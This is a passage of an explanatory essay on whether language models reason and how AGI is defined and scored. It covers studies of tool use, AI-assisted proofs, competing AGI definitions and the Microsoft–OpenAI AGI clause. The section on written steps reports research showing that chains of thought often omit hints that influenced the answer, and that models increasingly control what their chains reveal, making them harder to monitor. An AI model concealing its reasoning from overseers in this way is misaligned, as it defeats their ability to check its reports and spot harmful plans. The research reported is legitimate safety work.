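Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts to two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most of the data well, deviated in some cases and failed completely in one until they modified the problem. They present the formula as an alternative to a "collapse of reasoning". A good fit does not prove that errors arise inside the model the way they suppose, and the formula does not explain why chains of thought became shorter near the limit. But it shows that a model can do worse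 and worse on longer tasks without switching to a different kind of process.

### Stronger models, with and without code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested much stronger models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, on a different long task. The model has to reconstruct a hidden formula that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. Each of the formula's many terms equals 1 only when certain inputs are all 1, and the result is 1 when an odd number of terms equal 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and must find the next term. To do so, it works out what the known terms contribute to each row, removes that contribution and looks for the inputs that account for the rest.

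The researchers call the number of known terms the depth. At a depth of 127, the model has to evaluate about 4,000 combinations of row and term before it can find the new term. Each step is easy, and the model cannot have memorised the formulas because they are random. A guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

| Depth | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code |
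|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's attempts with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. Without code, both models were close to guessing at the larger depths, but they were almost always right when they could write and run a program.

Koplow and colleagues tested what the code contributed in a further experiment with two small Qwen models. They let each model solve one step with a program, left the program in view, and then switched off the model's ability to run code. Both models scored below 1% on the next step, even though the right procedure was in front of them. The algorithm in the prompt had likewise not helped the models in the Apple experiment. Both results suggest that the models are weak at carrying out long calculations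 token by token, though they may still know how to do them.

Whether a model that uses code is reasoning depends on what one wants to measure. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. The objection is strong for the Tower of Hanoi, but they exempt problems whose solution code is not already known, and Koplow's task comes much closer to that. In Koplow's task, the model has to understand an unfamiliar description and turn it into a working method, which is problem-solving even if a computer does the arithmetic. A developer can fairly claim this ability for the model together with its tools, but would have to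 report the scores without code to claim it for the model alone.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

In the Apple experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on medium-sized puzzles with its long chain of thought than without it, even when both versions could use the same number of tokens. This average improvement doesn't show whether any particular answer came from the steps in the chain of thought.

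*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chains of thought are faithful, meaning that they report what influenced the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model changed its answer to the hinted option, the hint had influenced it, and a faithful chain would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, so the chains often left out something that had influenced the answer. The steps that did appear may still have affected the answer. The experiment did not test this, because it did not alter those steps.

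Højer's evidence that invalid chains can still help comes from *Beyond Semantics*, in which Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of the steps that a standard search algorithm had taken. Models trained instead on records unrelated to the maze did about as well, and sometimes better. Wei and colleagues had found earlier that a row of dots in place of the steps did not help. The results may differ because Stechly's models could learn to use the extra tokens during training, while Wei's had never trained with the dots.

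Models also seem to need the written steps less than they did. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their chains of thought show when asked to. The institute wants people to be able to spot harmful plans in a model's chain of thought, and it says that no other method can yet fully replace reading the chain.

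The finding is also relevant to Højer's argument that "reasoning" in language models is strictly a matter of output format. If a model can solve a hard problem without producing that format, its ability must lie at least partly in computation the text does not show. The finding also weakens any claim that users can watch a model reason by reading its chain of thought. A model may thus be getting better at reasoning in the problem-solving sense while its answers depend less on stated steps.

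### Proofs that nobody had written

All the tests so far use problems with known solutions, so a sceptic can always suggest that a model was trained on something similar. That objection is much weaker for a problem that nobody had solved.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured, in essence, that no arrangement of *n* points in a plane could have many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a suitably scaled square grid. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

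By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to turn several numbers into several others. It held that such a function has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the function stretches small regions, is a constant other than zero. For instance, the function that takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the polynomial function that takes (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*) reverses it. Anyone can check the counterexample by calculating its determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is very quick to verify but that a brute-force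 search would be highly unlikely to find it.

The Riemann hypothesis is older and more famous than either. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm the next day that every step is valid.

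A program such as Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explained on the day of the announcement that people still have to check what the code proves, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement would be no use. Two organisations behind Lean and its library of mathematics, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, have since endorsed the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

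These results are strong evidence that language models do more than recall. No training data could have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. In the Erdős claims of October 2025, by contrast, a model had found solutions that were already in the literature. A proof is either valid or not, so the results do not depend on whether a benchmark is representative or a grader is lenient. Luck is also an implausible explanation, because so many steps have to fit together.

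Mirzadeh and colleagues, who doubted that language models could reason, defined logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. They stressed novelty to separate reasoning from memorised solutions. The 2026 results count as reasoning by that definition. A sceptic can still object that models recombine steps they have seen before. That may well be true, but human mathematicians also work largely with known techniques, and a proof is often new because it combines them in a new way.

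A list of solved problems doesn't show how reliable the models are, because it leaves out the problems that the same models tried and failed to solve. Even a very unreliable system can eventually succeed if there is a dependable way to check its proofs. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, then 5,000 independent attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success. A published proof therefore shows that a system can reach a result, but not how often it would do so or how much it would cost.

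The results also provide little evidence about the process that produced them. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of Alpöge's account, he steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one in which he might combine two ideas. Claude supplied a key idea near the end. The achievement was joint, and it is not clear how far either would have got alone. There is no version of the proof that people can follow. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean confirms that the steps are valid regardless of how they were found, so it provides no evidence about whether the model's chain of thought caused them. It also could not establish reasoning in Boghossian's sense, which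 requires a thinker whom others can hold responsible.

### The best answer and the dependable answer

Kelly and colleagues (2026), a group at Google, built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy but at least one model had got wrong. They gave it to 18 models, and the five best answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the wording or content.

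A fall to 86% means that the errors are spread over about 14% of the questions, most of which the model usually answers correctly. If it failed the same 3% every time, its score would stay at 97% however often it repeated the exam. If single tries on all the variants average 97%, the models are right about four times in five even on the questions they answer inconsistently. GSM-Symbolic had found the same inconsistency in much weaker models two years earlier.

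Not all of these results concern reasoning. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with questions in text. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture may still reason correctly from the wrong count. The questions were also developed from known failures, so the 86% figure does not estimate how often the models are consistent on everyday questions, where they may do better.

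Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The claim that a model can "reason" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the model has reached sound conclusions on hard problems, which the mathematical results of 2026 support beyond serious doubt. It may also mean that the model will reach a sound conclusion on any problem it is able to solve, and the exam shows that even the best models do not yet do this on easy questions. The first kind of ability is enough for a mathematician with a proof checker, since wrong attempts waste only time and computation. Someone who asks a single question and cannot check the answer needs the second.

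Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can nearly always do a simple sum about kiwis, so people infer the everyday skill from the exceptional one. That inference is unsafe for language models. A user who hears that a model can reason learns little about whether its next answer will be right, unless they also learn how often the model gets such questions right.

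## What does "AGI" mean, and why do its definitions disagree about the same system?

The term "artificial general intelligence" is much newer than the word "reasoning", and researchers adopted it for something that nobody had built. They and AI companies have since defined it by tasks, jobs, profits and the ability to learn new puzzles. The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition and fall well short under another, even when everyone accepts its test results.

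### From "thinking machines" to paid work

The ambition to build AGI is older than the term. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be able to grease a car, understand Shakespeare and play office politics. The term dates from 1997, according to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, and it caught on over the following years among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that they were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess.

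Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, belonged to this community. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser quotes Goertzel as recalling that people considered anyone who talked about real thinking machines "a nutcase". Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else was wasting their time on lesser goals.

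The group agreed on what it opposed more than on what it wanted. Cassio Pennachin and Goertzel described an AGI as a program that solves varied problems in varied domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence without mentioning feelings or human beings, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

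intelligence of agent *π* = the sum, over all environments *μ*, of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count for most: one that takes 10 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20. Nobody can use the formula as an exact test, because no general method exists for computing *K*. It also sets no threshold at which an agent becomes an AGI. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, add that it leaves aside the limited resources with which any real system has to work.

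OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Science News, the term once covered anything a person can do, including making coffee or repairing a car. As robotics fell behind, many in the field limited it to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones.

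The required level of performance rose as the range shrank. To "outperform" people, a system must do more than equal them. Goertzel and his colleagues had always expected machines to pass the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point", but they called the next stage artificial superintelligence (ASI). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI. He treats generality and level of performance as independent, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general even though they could barely write.

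### What each definition counts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) groups definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, identifying five families and one position that rejects any single threshold.

The most familiar definitions of AGI count the tasks at which a system matches humans. Google DeepMind has defined AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has described the common view of it as matching human performance at all tasks. As Fletcher and Vu Khan point out, "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person chosen at random, an average, or humanity as a whole. A system that beats the median adult at nine tasks out of ten and loses to almost everyone at the tenth would pass a definition that requires most tasks but fail one that requires all of them. Compared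 with the best person at each task, it may fail all ten. The help a system receives also matters, as Koplow and colleagues found when they let models run code.

OpenAI's Charter uses an economic definition, based on the human work a system could replace, but leaves open how to measure "most" work. In an economy of 60 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 40 surgeons who earn $100,000 each, a system that outperforms only the clerks covers 60% of the jobs but 31% of the wages. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann uses what he calls the Economic Turing Test, which an AI passes for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" and would apply it once AI could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The Charter also doesn't specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may have, or whether it must be cheaper than a person.

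Small differences in how a milestone is worded can change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median forecast was that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The full automation of labour sounds like nearly the same milestone, but respondents gave it even odds only by 2116, 69 years later.

A third family of definitions places systems on a grid. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies systems by the range of tasks they can do and how well they perform them. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.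 The paper grades autonomy separately, so a system needn't act alone to reach a high level. It placed ChatGPT and similar models of the time at Emerging AGI. Scientific American noted that the paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to establish the human percentiles.

Psychometric definitions of AGI borrow from tests of human intelligence. In 2025 a group of 33 authors led by Dan Hendrycks defined AGI as a system that is as versatile and capable as a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability, taken from a standard psychological theory. Under this definition, the comparison group is fairly precise, and strength in one area cannot make up for a serious weakness in another. The models they tested did well in areas that depend on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories. It is still uncertain whether a test designed for people measures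 the same ability in a machine, and evaluators have to decide how to weight the areas and which tools to allow.

The engineer François Chollet argues that all of these definitions measure the wrong thing, because a developer can produce skill at a task with enough training data. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. His ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Measuring intelligence this way depends on what counts as preparation and on whether such puzzles represent new tasks in general. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that ARC is "so specific and weird" and that nothing about it is general.

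Others refuse to set a threshold. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems require different abilities, and those abilities can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a softer version of this position in 2024, saying he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

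### Is AGI already here?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), compare that year's language models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, and every modern computer far exceeds it, but people still recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run programs of any kind. They argue that the first general AI can likewise have many faults, and that removing all of them, including those that people share, would produce a superintelligence, which is a different project.

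Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite as evidence the breadth of language models, which could deal with any topic people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, process images and sometimes sound as well as text, and work in dozens of languages. They attach most weight to a fifth kind of generality, the ability to follow instructions for a new task, given as a description or a few examples. A model that learns from its prompt can attempt anything a user can describe, unlike a narrow system, which performs the tasks its engineers had in mind. They also reject the demand that an AGI be built in a certain way, for instance with explicit logical symbols. They say a system's design is no objection if it passes a well-constructed test, and that critics should improve the test if it is too easy.

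In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues take individual people as their standard. Nobody is good at everything, and people misremember and reason badly, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, their university, they consider three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude almost all of humanity. They don't require a body either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Their case has since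 become stronger because the mathematical results of 2026 come close to the third tier, although a mathematician steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

Gary Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed the 2023 essay in a tradition of breathless predictions going back to Minsky. Marcus has long held that neural networks need machinery for manipulating symbols. Today's models do much of their best work with such machinery, in the form of programs and proof checkers, although they write the programs themselves.

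Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or spend so much computing power on a simple question. Goertzel, who has used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since its release in September 2026, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first point supports calling the system AGI if the standard is an ordinary person, since few people could do everything Goertzel can.

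A more serious objection is that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, but language models' results are too uneven to assume the same of them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that a model trained narrowly on the type of question in a professional exam may pass it and still not be qualified as a lawyer or doctor. Judging models "the same way" as people therefore credits them with abilities that testers have not checked. Chen and colleagues can answer that models have now done well in so many fields that we can observe their breadth without having to infer it. That is a good reply about range, but it doesn't settle whether a model is reliable within each field or can keep learning on the job.

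The philosophical reply *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because many readers associate "AGI" with the definition in OpenAI's Charter. In late 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met that definition, and Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected the claim. Excellent programming would satisfy the definition for one group of occupations, but most paid work is in other occupations. If "general" means what it meant to the researchers who contrasted it with "narrow", Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right in 2023. Their argument gives no reason to think that a system outperforms people at most jobs, and they did not claim that one does.

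### One claim, six verdicts

To show how much depends on the definition, Aguilera Briones applies all six positions to one claim: current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is a reconstruction of an argument common from 2023 to 2025, not a quotation. Its two premises are that outperforming such an adult on these tasks is enough for AGI, and that current systems do so.

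The framework first grades each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether it provides a usable test, whether it requires breadth, whether it states the role of autonomy, how precisely it names the standard of comparison, and whether its meaning stays the same over time.

| What the definition counts | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
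| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | AGI, if one accepts the chosen tasks |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Range and level | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | "Emerging", below competent AGI |
| Psychometric profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not AGI |
| Learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not AGI |
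| No single threshold | Low | – | – | – | – | No verdict |

The claim holds only under the performance family of definitions, because these let the person making the claim choose the tasks, even after seeing the results. If the tasks are essays, summaries and exam questions, the system will pass. The psychometric definition also compares the system with a well-educated adult, but requires it to match that adult in all ten areas, so a system with poor long-term memory fails. The claim is less demanding than its mention of an educated adult suggests, because it doesn't require the system to do everything such an adult can do.

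The verdict under Chollet's definition is based on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that people find easy. This is weak evidence about the claim because entries ran offline on limited hardware, so the score does not measure the largest commercial models.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring alone, and calls the result a plausibility argument that still needs independent raters. The evidence comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. The low grades for the performance family call for extra caution because the definition graded there is also Aguilera Briones's own reconstruction. A real definition in that family could earn better grades by fixing its tasks and comparison group in advance. These limits don't affect the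 comparison between the two uses of "well-educated adult", because it depends on the wording of the definitions, which anyone can check without trusting the scores.

A supporter of the claim may reply that the strict definitions set the wrong standard, since a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do is important whether or not it can solve grid puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but points out that it is a reason to choose one definition over another, a choice that more test results cannot settle.

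For this reason, the framework also includes an audit of who controls a definition: who wrote it, who gains from a verdict, who decides whether a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who may change the rule. The audit produces no score, and a definition isn't false just because its author has an interest in it. OpenAI wrote the Charter definition and can gain from either verdict. A verdict that AGI has arrived helps it raise money, while a verdict that it hasn't can reduce its exposure to regulation. The Charter names nobody to certify AGI and provides no appeal. The psychometric definition rests on a theory that predates the dispute, but the group that adapted the theory to machines also runs the tests. Chollet's benchmarks have public rules and numbered versions, though their designers still control the puzzles.

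Countries that adopt such definitions usually had no part in writing them. Aguilera Briones, who works in Mexico, argues that these countries should at least be able to contest a definition before they base regulations on it, and discloses a professional interest in that conclusion.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, the meaning of AGI had financial consequences under an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI said on its website, as quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*, that its board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that such a system was excluded from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's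 lawsuit against Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter.

OpenAI thus had a reason to declare AGI and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, under a definition that left much open to dispute. Some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, but the company agreed to it because it was so far behind in AI. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) describes the board's power to declare AGI as the only risk to Microsoft's access to the technology, which otherwise ran to 2030.

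A further agreement in 2023 reportedly added a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accounts differ on how this test fitted with the earlier wording. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an addition to the Charter's test. Futurism describes a separate declaration of "sufficient AGI". It also says that OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

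A profit threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures commercial success rather than what a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a modest system with a billion customers, or earn nothing by giving away a system that outperformed everyone. The parties could also have disagreed about whether the threshold had been met, because the reported test was the ability to generate the profits, so they would have had to agree on a forecast.

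In October 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Less now depended on the panel's verdict, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its exclusive rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and the sharing of revenue could still end with AGI, though the research access would end in 2030 at the latest. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

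On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. The companies did not say why they dropped it, so its removal does not prove that they found the definition unworkable. They replaced it with dates and a payment cap, which accountants can check without judging whether a system is intelligent.

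### An incoherent idea, or a blurred edge?

The definitions may disagree because there is no single thing to define, as Gopnik's view implies. Aguilera Briones makes a more moderate case using the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term such as "art" that both describes and praises. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about such terms even when they agree on the facts, because they value different things. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask why, if AGI is so momentous, its arrival would not be obvious. They argue that a company's declaration of AGI would have no consequences for businesses or policymakers. Microsoft was an exception when they wrote, but only because it had signed a contract that attached consequences to such a declaration.

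The other explanation is that AGI, like many useful concepts, has no sharp boundary. In 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared it to driving into the San Francisco Bay Area. People disagree about where the area begins, but this doesn't matter to a driver who is still hundreds of miles away. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, similarly calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud". In the early 2000s, every system was so far from meeting any definition that the term was useful for indicating a general direction. Toner thinks today's systems are inside the cloud, meeting some definitions but falling well short of others, so the term is now misleading.

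The comparison with the Bay Area explains why researchers could use the term "AGI" for years without settling its meaning. It also answers the objection that the term is incoherent, since a place can exist without a precise boundary. But the comparison fits current AI systems less well. A driver who continues towards San Francisco soon crosses every proposed boundary, whereas AI systems improve at different rates on different tasks. Toner observes that if they had progressed evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a doctoral graduate, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, a model can help to prove a famous theorem and still answer easy questions inconsistently. The definitions also measure different things, so a system could meet a definition based on task performance years before it meets the economic one, if it ever does.

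A vague word still works for saying that AI will become far more capable than it is now, and Toner suggests "superintelligence." For predictions that the world will change at a certain point, Toner recommends naming the point, such as the full automation of AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These descriptions are also imprecise, but people are unlikely to confuse them, and the first could happen long before the last.

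## Can progress towards AGI be expressed as a score?

Researchers can express progress towards AGI as a score once they have chosen a definition, a set of tests and a rule for combining the results. Each choice can change the score greatly. For example, nearly the same ten test results give OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) a score of 57%, 24% or 0%, depending on the rule for combining them.

### Levels and profiles

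Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed the "Levels of AGI" grid. Its rows are levels of performance, from Emerging to Superhuman. (The level for the 99th percentile, once called "Virtuoso", is now "Exceptional".) Its two columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined set of tasks, from general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow.

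To reach a level, a general system must meet that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks. The thresholds are percentiles of skilled adults (the 50th for Competent, the 90th for Expert), so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were Competent at writing short essays and simple programs, but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

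The result depends on how many tasks count as "most". A system might beat 95% of skilled adults at seven tasks out of ten, 60% at two more, and 30% at the last. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means 70% of tasks, Competent if it means 90%, and only Emerging if it means every task. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, and they leave both the share and the list of tasks open. This makes it easier to rule out a level than to confirm one. A few tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot may be enough to rule a level out, but a tester needs the full set of tasks to confirm it.

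Having only two columns also hides differences in breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes these degrees as depending on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. Aguilera Briones adds that the two-column framework has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or its choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to Google DeepMind.

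In March 2026 a DeepMind group that included Morris and Shane Legg published a plan for the missing tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The tasks would be private to limit contamination, and a third party would audit the tasks and the results.

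The result is a profile showing the percentage of the people the system outperforms in each faculty. It doesn't require anyone to choose weights for a total score, and it keeps weaknesses visible. But profiles are easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. This is true within each faculty, but fewer than half of people are above the median in all ten. The share would be only one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, but it is larger because they are related. Such a system would therefore have a better all-round record than a typical adult.

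The comparison group has also changed since 2023. A system that drafts contracts better than 90% of adults may do it worse than most lawyers, so the same system can have a high percentile in the new framework and a low level in the old one.

Burnell and colleagues say they measure what a system accomplishes, not how. Yet their entry on reasoning adds that automatic pattern matching would not typically count. A test that scores only answers cannot exclude it, so their framework does not settle whether language models reason or match patterns. They would test each system together with its built-in tools, and they acknowledge the drawback. A model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, and a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system can go online.

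The profiles in their paper describe invented systems. Several areas still lacked good tests, and Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Ten abilities and one total

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tested existing AI systems on ten abilities, each worth 10 points. A system that scores all 100 counts as AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people.

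| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The points for each ability come from smaller tests. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), understanding what other people know and believe (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, understanding other people and planning, half the points for induction, and none for adaptation, which requires working out an unstated rule from feedback.

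Long-term memory storage means retaining new information from recent experience. Sample questions ask for the name of someone the system met yesterday, or the main conflict in a film it saw last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues note that users often make up for this missing memory by putting long texts, such as an entire codebase, into a model's context. They call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

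Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but let the tester choose the questions. A developer therefore cannot simply train a model on a fixed list of answers, but two testers may get different totals. The published totals also describe old models. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, so the published total of 57% is a poor guide to current systems.

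### What the average hides

Because the total is an average, a system needs full marks in every ability to reach 100%, but below that, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% despite having a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

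A geometric mean is much less forgiving. For ten results, it is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. For GPT-5 it is

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × **0** × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

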